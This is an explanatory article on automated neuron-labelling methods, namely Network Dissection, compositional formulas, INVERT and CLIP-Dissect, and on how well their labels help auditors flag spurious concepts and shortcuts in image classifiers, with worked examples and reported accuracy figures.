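# Automated neuron labelling for flagging spurious concepts in vision models

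## What spurious concepts are and how labelled units are meant to reveal them

Automated neuron labelling methods describe in words what the internal parts of an image-recognition network respond to. A program gives each part a short label, such as "dog snout" or "watermark", and an auditor reads the labels to check how the network works. One purpose is to find networks that reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

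For example, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a market-approved skin-cancer classifier on images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They then added digital scale bars, the small rulers that show a lesion's size, to the same images and tested it again. Without a bar, the classifier got 87.9% of the moles right. With four of the six styles of bar, that share fell to between 43.9% and zero, so in the worst case it classified every mole as a melanoma. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly. Since the lesions were the same throughout, the bars must have caused the drop. The reason is less certain, but doctors may measure suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones, in which case bars and melanomas would have appeared together in the training images.

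### Spurious concepts, shortcuts and Clever Hans behaviour

If that explanation is right, the scale bar is a spurious concept for the class "melanoma", meaning a visual feature that occurs with the class in the training data but is not part of what makes an image belong to it. A shortcut is a classifier's reliance on a spurious concept. The distinction matters in an audit because a classifier can ignore scale bars even when its training set is full of them.

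*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines spurious correlations formally. A task maps some features of the data, $F_{input}$, to a target such as the class. People consider a subset of these features, $F_{relevant}$, to be the proper grounds for the decision. Any correlation between the target and an input feature outside $F_{relevant}$ is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The definition doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation, so a feature that appears with the class in every training image can still be spurious.

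Whether a concept is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use a standard example in which a network must sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and networks trained on such photographs often rely on the background. The water is spurious if the purpose is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but it would be relevant if the purpose were to classify them by habitat, in which case the shape of the bill would be spurious. A person has to decide which purpose is intended, because it can't be determined from the images or the network.

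Spurious correlations also differ in where they come from. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so that correlation exists in the world and would remain even with more careful data collection. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation is an accident of data collection, and more careful collection would remove it.

Networks pick up such features because ordinary training rewards correct outputs regardless of which features produced them. The network receives an image and the label "waterbird", but nothing indicates that the label refers to the bird rather than the lake. If the lake is easier to learn, or varies less from image to image than the bird, the network tends to rely on the lake.

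Researchers often call the result Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading involuntary cues in the body language of the person in front of him. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes similar behaviour in an older type of image classifier, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, which nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the classifier's output for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

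Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, describe the Clever Hans effect as being "right for the wrong reasons", which means the same as relying on a shortcut. Terminology varies across the field. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that research communities working on this problem mostly cite their own members.

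The horse classifier had scored very well on test images, as is common in such cases. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) explains that a shortcut can stay hidden as long as the held-out images share the correlation found in the training images, but causes systematic errors once the model is used on images where the correlation no longer holds. To find the shortcut earlier, an auditor has to look at something other than accuracy, such as the network's internals.

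### Units and the images that activate them

An image classifier processes a picture in layers, each made of many units. A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel. A channel applies the same small learned filter at every position of its input, so its output is a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern is present. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ in image $x$ as $a_u(x,p)$. A neuron outside the convolutional layers usually outputs a single number for the whole image. "Activation" can refer to either the number or the map.

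No one specifies what each unit in a network will respond to. Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and hangars. One of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, even though airplanes were not among the training labels.

To discover something like this, a researcher runs a collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the network and records every unit's activation on every image. The researcher then sorts the images by one unit's activation to find those that activate it most. If the unit produces a map of activations, the images are often sorted by the map's peak value. Bau and colleagues also highlight the part of each image where the activation is in the top 1% of all values the unit produces across the probe dataset. Studies differ in how many top images they keep. Hernandez, Schwettmann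 and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used 15 per unit. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, used 30 in their main experiments after finding that the summary they computed from the images had stabilised by that number.

The images that activate a unit most strongly do not always have an obvious feature in common. Hernandez and colleagues describe one unit that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. Someone who glanced at its top-activating images could easily mislabel it "grass" or "animals".

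### Why auditors want labels

A person can look at fifteen images and name a common theme, but a single network can have thousands of units to label. Hernandez and colleagues collected human descriptions for 3,904 units in one network, a ResNet152, which at fifteen images per unit comes to more than 58,000 highlighted images. Across seven networks, paid annotators wrote about 60,000 descriptions, three for each of 20,000 units. Hernandez and colleagues used these to train a program that describes units automatically. Repeating the human labelling for each new network would be impractical, since a unit's position in a layer gives no hint of what it will respond to after training. Dreyer and colleagues remark that earlier studies had found units for watermarks more or less by chance, whereas their own method lets an auditor search for such units on purpose.

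The most familiar alternative is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that counted most towards the network's output. Each map explains one prediction. It shows where the evidence is, but a person has to work out what the evidence is. In the horse case, the map highlighted the lower left corner of a picture, and somebody then had to recognise the tag there, suspect that it mattered, and check whether other horse pictures had one. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that this is laborious and scales badly. They wrote a program that groups similar maps across a whole dataset, and used it to find a second shortcut that they had missed when they inspected maps from all twenty classes themselves. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the image border.

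A map of one image also cannot show a spurious feature that the image lacks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment with a patch planted in the training images of a two-class task, and points out that if the test image lacks the patch, no method that analyses only that image can show it. A unit that responds to the patch would still be in the network, and the right probe images would reveal it.

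The strongest evidence that existing tools were inadequate comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They built models that verifiably relied on planted signals and tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal this to a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency-type methods also wrongly flagged models that did not rely on the signal. These results should temper expectations of labelled units too, because one of the three kinds, concept activation, is closely related to them. It tests whether a network is sensitive to a concept that the user supplies.

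Labels are meant to reduce the guessing. An auditor can read through the labels for a class, or search them for a term such as "watermark", and flag suspicious units. A flag records that a labelled unit appears to carry a spurious concept for a given class. Bykov (2026), in *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks*, proposes labelling units with text to identify biases. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) criticises most earlier work for still depending on human inspection to pick out spurious features, and instead uses the relations between a network's internal features to find them automatically.

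### How a program puts words to images

Many labelling methods choose from a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of words or phrases. They score every entry against a unit and keep the best match. Early work such as *Network Dissection* (2017) needed images in which people had already marked the concepts. Later methods often avoid this manual marking by using an image–text model, most commonly CLIP.

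Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a text into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Each training step used a batch of $N$ = 32,768 true pairs, which gives $N^2$ possible pairings of an image with a text. Training adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the $N$ correct pairings and lower that of the over a billion wrong ones ($N^2 - N$). The cosine similarity of an image vector $I$ and a text vector $T$ is $I \cdot T / (\lVert I \rVert \lVert T \rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, anyone can compare any picture with any phrase by encoding both and computing their cosine similarity.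 To find the best description of a picture in a vocabulary, a program does this for every entry and picks the one with the highest similarity.

One entry always scores highest, even if none describes the unit well. Dreyer and colleagues therefore accept a label only if it scores better than an empty text, and otherwise leave the unit unlabelled.

CLIP also relies on shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues found that it represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a written logo in the corner. They then trained a classifier on CLIP's image vectors to distinguish types of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original pictures to 80.5% when they added a logo to every one. They attribute this to CLIP's training, in which writing in a picture often helps to match the picture with its text. Sensitivity to writing should help CLIP identify a unit that responds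 to watermarks, but it could also bias the label towards writing when a few of a unit's top-activating images happen to contain some.

### The five premises of an audit

Dreyer and colleagues applied their labelling method to a melanoma network and found, among others, a unit labelled as a measurement scale bar. That label alone does not prove that the network relies on rulers. Judging a classifier from a list of labels requires five premises, which the sections below test.

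1. The label names what the unit responds to. A unit labelled "scale bar" might in fact respond to any row of thin parallel lines, hairs included.

2. The named concept is spurious for the class. Dreyer and colleagues note that wheels are reasonable evidence for a sports car and should be irrelevant to an ox. The same label can therefore deserve a flag for one class and none for another.

3. The unit affects the class decision. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) observes that matching a unit to a concept does not reveal whether removing the unit would change how the network handles that concept. Finding out takes an intervention such as ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero or another fixed value and measures what happens to the output.

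4. The vocabulary and the probe images cover the shortcuts that matter. If the list has no entry for scale bars, no unit can receive that label. If no probe image contains a scale bar, the unit may never activate strongly enough to attract attention. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, consider this a limit on every technique that characterises units by means of a dataset.

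5. Each shortcut sits in units that a method can label one by one. Some units are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of such units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. A network might also spread its response to scale bars so thinly over many units that none of them looks like a scale-bar unit.

An auditor needs more of these premises to rule out further shortcuts than to report one. To report that a classifier relies on scale bars, the auditor needs only three: the unit's label is right, scale bars are spurious for the class, and the unit influences the decision. A researcher can check all three for that unit. To report that a classifier has no shortcuts beyond those flagged, the auditor also needs coverage to be complete and every shortcut to sit in a single unit. Failures of these two premises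 are much harder to notice, because a missed shortcut is not on the list to be checked.

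## Labels from annotated image regions

When people have already outlined the objects, parts and surfaces in the probe images, a program can record where a unit is active and label the unit with the concept whose outlines best match those areas. *Network Dissection* established this approach, and several later methods follow it with a different measure of fit or a wider choice of labels.

### How Network Dissection assigns a label

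The probe dataset is Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". It merges five older image collections and labels 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Each concept comes with masks, which are grids the size of the image with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to the concept and a 0 everywhere else. Masks can overlap, so a pixel on a black cat's leg belongs to "cat", "leg" and "black". Scenes and textures have no outlines, so their masks cover the whole image. The number of examples varies widely by type of concept. On average, a colour appears in 59,250 images, an object in 491 and a scene in 38.

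For each unit $k$, the program goes through six steps.

1. It runs every Broden image $x$ through the network and records the unit's activation map.
2. It finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all maps: $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Every unit has its own threshold, so a unit with large activations in general gains no advantage.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest original values.
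4. It keeps the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. They form the unit's own mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. It compares this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$ by computing their intersection over union (IoU):

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. It gives the unit the concept with the highest IoU as its label, provided that the IoU is above 0.04. Otherwise the unit remains unlabelled.

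The IoU is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 for masks that don't overlap to 1 for identical masks. Both counts leave out images with no annotations of the concept's type, because an image from the texture collection, for instance, may well show a lamp that nobody outlined.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

The cut-off is lenient. Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, a concept covers 1,000, and 50 pixels belong to both. The union is 200 + 1,000 − 50 = 1,150 pixels, so the IoU is 50/1,150, or about 0.043. The unit counts as a detector for the concept even though three quarters of its active pixels lie outside the concept.

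The overlap is still well above chance. If the 200 active pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset has 40,000 pixels and the concept covers 2.5% of them. A unit unrelated to the concept would then overlap with it on about 5 pixels, not 50. A score just above the cut-off is therefore decent evidence that the unit is related to the concept, but poor evidence that the label describes most of what the unit responds to.

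Measurements on real units show a similar gap. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied a scene classifier whose units they had labelled by a different method. One unit was labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a road). It was active to some degree on 95.5% of images that showed one, but also on 85.0% of images that did not. When they counted only activations above 40% of the unit's maximum, it still responded to 19.7% of the images without a central reservation.

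The IoU also depends on the concept's size. Since the threshold keeps only 0.5% of positions, a unit that is active only on sky can still cover just a small part of it. If a concept covers a fraction $f$ of all pixels, the highest possible IoU is roughly $0.005/f$, which falls below 0.04 once the concept covers more than an eighth of them. A unit that responds only to a very large background could therefore get no label.

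Thin marks also score badly because the activation maps are coarse. In a ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, the last convolutional layer turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 map, so each value stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. A ruler 100 pixels long and 3 pixels thick covers 300 pixels, but it crosses at least four blocks, which together contain 4,096 pixels. Even a unit active on exactly these blocks would score only about 0.07.

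*Network Dissection* reports that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but hardly affect which networks have more of them. The choice of cut-off therefore matters little for comparing networks, which was the method's original purpose. But an auditor relies on individual labels and would do better to read each one with its IoU.

### How human raters judged the labels

The team tested the labels on AlexNet, an early convolutional network that they had trained to recognise scenes. In an earlier study, three people had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and written a short phrase for the unit. New raters now saw fifteen such patches with a phrase and voted on whether it described most of them. Some phrases were human-written and others came from Network Dissection, but the raters did not know which. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*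 (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in more detail.

| Layer | Units in the test | Network Dissection labels accepted | Human-written labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

The test covered only units for which raters had already confirmed a human description, so it doesn't measure how accurate the labels are for other units. Within the fifth layer, the results varied with the type of concept. For scene units, raters accepted 86% of the automatic labels and 81% of the human-written ones. For texture units, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human-written ones. There were only about twenty units of each type, but the difference is large enough to make automatic labels for textures more doubtful than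 those for scenes.

Some disagreements between the automatic labels and people's descriptions would matter in an audit. One unit was automatically labelled "crosswalk", but people had written "horizontal lines". If the people were right, the unit may also respond to blinds and fences, and an auditor who relied on the "crosswalk" label would look for the wrong shortcut.

The acceptance rates may also be too high, because the raters saw only the patches with the highest activations. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that such patches may not represent a unit's overall behaviour. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this kind of test cannot detect overly broad labels. For example, if a unit responds only to pets, all its top-activating images show animals, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score.

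### Labels that combine several concepts

A unit may respond to something that no single vocabulary entry describes. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore allows a label to be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Applying these operators pixel by pixel to the concepts' masks gives the formula's mask. For example, the mask for "water AND NOT blue" contains the pixels that are in the mask for water but not in the mask for blue. The IoU then measures how well the formula fits, just as it does for a single concept.

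The vocabulary had 1,105 concepts, which give far too many formulas to try them all, so the method used beam search. This search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one more concept in every permitted way, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats the last two steps until the formulas reach a set length.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts, as in Network Dissection, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, since a longer formula is kept only if it fits at least as well as the shorter ones, but the formulas can also correct a label that would mislead an auditor. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula listed baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball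 courts and other sports grounds, excluded football fields, and raised the IoU to 0.17.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Some meaningful units still had formulas that were hard to interpret. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense only after looking at the images and noticing that all three have vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so no formula could include that concept.

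The formulas also revealed some unwanted dependencies. A unit with a strong connection to the class "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks trained on the same images did not make this mistake, so it was probably a quirk of this network rather than a correlation that any network would learn from the data.

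### Finding the best formula with certainty

Beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard a formula early that would have become the best with one more concept. *Network Dissection* avoids this by testing every concept, but testing every formula is not feasible. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) made the search faster, but its guarantee covers only the formulas that beam search would reach.

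*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first method guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. The method assumes that a formula uses each concept at most once, grows by one concept at a time, and uses only the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT. None of these connectives can mark a pixel outside all the masks it combines.

The method separates pixels with exactly one annotation from those with several. For pixels with one annotation, the effect of adding a concept is known exactly: OR adds the new concept's pixels, AND removes all pixels in this group, and AND NOT changes nothing. For pixels with several annotations, the program computes only the smallest and largest possible overlap, which is much quicker than combining the masks. From these numbers it derives a lower and an upper bound on the IoU that each unfinished formula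 could still reach. It always continues with the formula that has the highest upper bound, and discards any formula whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. Since the upper bound is never too low, the program cannot discard the best formula.

With Broden's overlapping masks and formulas of up to three concepts, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take about 400 million hours. A beam search guided by the same bounds took about two minutes, so an auditor with thousands of units might run the full search only on the few that look suspicious.

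The comparison suggests that beam search usually came close to the best formula. It missed that formula for 9% of the units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. But where the two searches disagreed, the best formula's mean IoU was only slightly higher, at 0.077 compared with 0.073 in the ResNet. Since "best" means only the highest IoU for the given masks and threshold, a poor label is more likely to come from the vocabulary or the measure than from the search.

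A few of the differences change a label's meaning more than its score. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, a combination that never appears in the dataset. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and excludes only flowers in dining rooms, which do appear.

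### INVERT: image labels instead of masks

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that works without masks. It requires only information about whether an image contains a concept, not where. INVERT reduces each activation map to one number, usually its average, so it can also label units that output a single number. It then measures how well this number separates images with the concept from images without it.

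The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the images with the concept lie above it and what share of the others do. The area under it has a simpler meaning: it is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. If $f(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, $P$ is the set of images with the concept and $N$ the set of images without it, then

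$$AUC = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (x, y) \text{ with } x \in N,\ y \in P \text{ and } f(x) < f(y)}{|N| \cdot |P|}$$

An AUC of 1 means that every image with the concept activates the unit more than every image without it, and 0.5 is chance level. The AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney U statistic, so it can be tested for significance. Bykov and colleagues wanted a significance test because the IoUs of accepted labels are often so small that a reader may wonder whether they are accidental. INVERT also builds formulas by beam search.

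A comparison of INVERT with Network Dissection used the output units of classifiers, where the correct label is the class name. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, INVERT identified 73.2% of the classes correctly and Network Dissection 19.2%. This test disadvantages Network Dissection, because these units output one number per image and have no location to match with a mask. The results were closer on two networks that assign a class to each pixel. INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1% on one, and both scored 95.2% on the other.

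A high AUC can be misleading when a concept is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 images show a garbage truck, and a unit is more active on 500 other images than on any of these 50. Each garbage truck image ranks above 9,450 of the 9,950 other images, so the AUC is 0.95, although none of the 500 top-activating images shows a garbage truck. The significance test would not reveal this problem, since the association between the unit and garbage trucks is real.

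Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of fit. In one test, they deleted the annotations for a unit's correct concept from a random half of the images that had it, which should lower the score. The IoU fell noticeably for 93.6% of units, but INVERT's form of the AUC did so for only 52.8%. Both measures passed the opposite test, which wrongly added the concept to other images. INVERT's measure is therefore prone to favour labels that are too narrow.

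Bykov and colleagues had noticed the tendency and let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. One unit's label, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3% of the images. When they required at least 1%, the label became a formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. No setting is obviously correct, and an auditor may want to see both labels.

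### What masks add to an audit and what they cost

The main advantage of masks is that they show where in an image a concept appears. In the waterbird photographs, for example, the image labels "waterbird" and "water" apply to nearly the same pictures, so a unit that responds to the lake and a unit that responds to the bird would have similar AUCs for both concepts. Masks make the two units easy to tell apart, because one is active on the lake's pixels and the other on the bird's. An auditor who suspects a background shortcut needs to make this distinction.

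Comparing a unit's activations with masks can miss the effect of nearby objects. Each value in an activation map depends on a wide area of the picture, so a unit can be active in one place because of something next to it. The earlier example of a unit that responds to grass near animals would match the masks for grass. A formula such as "grass AND animal" would not help, since hardly any pixel belongs to both. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" to future work, and some later methods include relative position.

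Labelling neurons from annotated regions requires somebody to outline every concept in every probe image, whereas an image label takes a single yes or no. The difference is clearest when an auditor wants to add a concept. INVERT, which uses image labels, had labelled one unit of an ImageNet classifier "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that such classifiers rely on Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the probe dataset. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, and the unit had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton". A saliency map for one picture of a carton then showed, without any masks, that the unit was responding to the watermark and not to the box.

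Auditors who need masks could use a dataset that already has them, but its concepts may not suit the network. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) used a dataset of annotated scenes to label neurons in a classifier of bird species. Some of the resulting labels, such as "pool table" and "car", were irrelevant to classifying birds. The paper proposes generating the masks instead. The user lists concepts, and a segmentation model creates the masks by assigning a concept to every pixel. For the bird classifier, 100 participants rated the relevance of the resulting labels at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for labels from the scene dataset.

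Generated masks introduce their own errors. On scene images that also had human annotations, the two kinds of mask gave similar IoUs, but for the highest range of activations they agreed on only 56% of the concepts in the labels. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player", but others were mistakes. In one case, the segmentation model mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin consider such mistakes easy to spot by looking at the images, but they also found that current segmentation models handle visual patterns poorly, which units often respond to.

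## Labels from image–text similarity

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for annotated probe images. It uses CLIP to estimate how well each probe image fits each vocabulary entry, so an auditor can add a concept by adding a line to a text file.

### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a label

The method takes a network, $N$ probe images and a vocabulary of $M$ concepts. In most of the experiments, the vocabulary was the 20,000 most common English words. The method works in three steps.

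1. CLIP encodes every image and every concept. The program multiplies each image vector $I_i$ by each text vector $T_j$ and stores the results in a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns: $P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$. Column $j$ is CLIP's estimate of how well concept $j$ fits each image.
2. The program runs the same images through the network under study. For unit $k$, it averages each activation map over all positions, which gives one number per image. These $N$ numbers form the vector $q_k$.
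3. It compares $q_k$ with every column of $P$ and labels the unit with the concept whose column matches best.

The matrix does not depend on the network, so an auditor can compute it once and reuse it for every unit and for other networks.

The third step needs a definition of "matches best", and the results depend heavily on it. Oikarinen and Weng tested four measures on the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary.

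| Measure | Correct labels, ImageNet validation images | Correct labels, average of four probe datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 76.8% |

Oikarinen and Weng think cosine similarity, which CLIP uses to compare vectors, does poorly here because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on 100 images and 0.1 on the other 49,900. The strong activations add up to 500 and the weak ones to 4,990. If CLIP's values are of similar size for all images, the weak activations contribute about ten times as much to the comparison, although they may be little more than noise. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that cosine similarity is also very sensitive to a unit's average activation, so adding the same constant to every activation can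 change the result.

Rank reorder rearranges the unit's activations in the order in which CLIP ranks the images for a concept, then measures how far the rearranged list is from the original. The other two measures focus on the top-activating images.

### Pointwise mutual information and SoftWPMI

Pointwise mutual information compares how probable a concept is for a particular set of images with how probable it is in general. WPMI is a weighted version. If $B_k$ is the set of images that activate unit $k$ most, the score of concept $t$ is

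$$\text{WPMI}(t, k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction for concepts that fit almost anything. To get the probabilities, the program first converts each row of $P$ into positive numbers that add up to 1 over the vocabulary:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{a P_{i,m}}}{\sum_j e^{a P_{i,j}}}$$

A larger $a$ makes the best-fitting concepts stand out more. The probability that the concept fits the whole set, $p(t \mid B_k)$, is the product of $p(t \mid x)$ over the images in the set. For $p(t)$, the program averages this product over all units in the layer. A word that suits the top-activating images of many units therefore has a high $p(t)$, which lowers its score. This should help against vague labels, but it also means that a unit's label depends partly on the other units in the layer. In a layer with many dog units, the score for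 "dog" drops, and the unit may get the name of a breed instead.

WPMI needs a fixed number of top-activating images, 28 in these experiments, although the best number could differ from unit to unit. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a probability of belonging to the set:

$$\text{SoftWPMI}(t, k) = \sum_x \log\big(1 + p(x \in B_k)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

An image that certainly belongs contributes $\log p(t \mid x)$, as in WPMI. An image that certainly doesn't belong contributes $\log 1 = 0$.

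In an invented example, three images belong to a unit's top set with probability 1, 0.5 and 0. The concept "beach" has probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 for these images, and "palm tree" has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. (These figures are simplified, since each image's probabilities would add up to 1 in a real run.) For "beach", the first image gives a factor of 0.8, the second gives 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.7, and the third gives 1, so the product is 0.56. For "palm tree", the factors are 0.3, 0.8 and 1, so the product is 0.24. The probability of 0.9 for the third image has no effect because that image is not in the set.

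Before the correction for common words, "beach" has the higher product, 0.56 against 0.24 for "palm tree". If the average product over all units in the layer is 0.28 for "beach" and 0.04 for "palm tree", then with $\lambda = 1$ the scores become log(0.56/0.28) = log 2 and log(0.24/0.04) = log 6, so the unit gets the label "palm tree".

Oikarinen and Weng set the probability of membership to decrease from 0.998 for the top-activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and to 0 for all others. This is nearly the same as using a fixed set of 100 images, but keeping the probabilities slightly below 1 limits how much one unusual image can lower a label's score. In WPMI, an image to which CLIP gives a probability of one in a million multiplies the product by a millionth. In SoftWPMI, the factor cannot fall below 0.002 for the top image or 0.03 for the hundredth.

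### CLIP-Dissect's speed and the quality of its labels

CLIP-Dissect labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds. On the same hardware, the description program by Hernandez and colleagues took about 55 minutes, Network Dissection more than 4 hours, and the compositional method of Mu and Andreas well over 14 hours. CLIP-Dissect is fast enough for an auditor to relabel a network after every change to the vocabulary or the probe images. Such changes affect the results; SoftWPMI's 95.0% in the table fell to 46.2% when the probe images were the small photographs of CIFAR-100.

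Output units are an easy test because each one has a known purpose. For other units, Oikarinen and Weng asked two raters whether the label matched the ten images that activated the unit most. They sampled 500 random units from five layers in each of two networks. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0, and the average was 0.655. The paper describes this as a good match for 65.5% of units, but "maybe" votes also raise the average, so the share with a clearly correct label could be lower. The average ranged from 0.41 in one middle layer to about 0.81 in the first layers.

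In a larger study, paid online raters gave the labels 3.57 out of 5 and random words from the vocabulary 2.61, which suggests that some raters were generous. Both studies showed raters only top-activating images, so, like the earlier rater tests, they could not reveal when a label was too broad.

A low SoftWPMI score can indicate a bad label. Units scoring above 0.16 had an average rating of 0.75, while those scoring 0.16 or below averaged 0.53. Labelling only the units above 0.16 would leave 22% of the units in the ResNet-50 and 30% in a ResNet-18 unlabelled.

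### Labels at too high a level

CLIP-Dissect tends to name a higher-level concept than the one a unit responds to. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it labelled a unit that probably responds to blue "underwater" and one that probably responds to stripes "zebra". It missed a third unit's response to white backgrounds. Part of the reason is that the method averages a unit's activation over all positions in the image and gives CLIP the whole image. If a unit responds to blue and most of the blue probe images show divers and fish, "underwater" matches those images very well.

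Later comparisons found similar tendencies in deeper layers. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection to 100 random resamples of the probe data. CLIP-Dissect tended to assign more abstract concepts, but its concepts were also more varied and sometimes included ones that Network Dissection had missed. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compared labels for a unit in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its own method labelled the unit with specific features such as "short dense coat", while CLIP-Dissect and another CLIP-based method gave only coarse labels such as "dog".

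These errors could mislead an auditor in either direction. The label "underwater" on a unit that matters for the class "shark" suggests a background shortcut, but the unit may respond to any blue surface. The label "dog" on a unit that matters for a class of dogs looks harmless, even if the unit responds to a texture also found in carpets.

The method is also limited by how well CLIP can match images to concepts. Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on specialised images, such as astronomical ones, unless a suitable image–text model replaces CLIP. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) keeps the same three steps and SoftWPMI but replaces CLIP with an image–text model for mammograms (breast X-rays).

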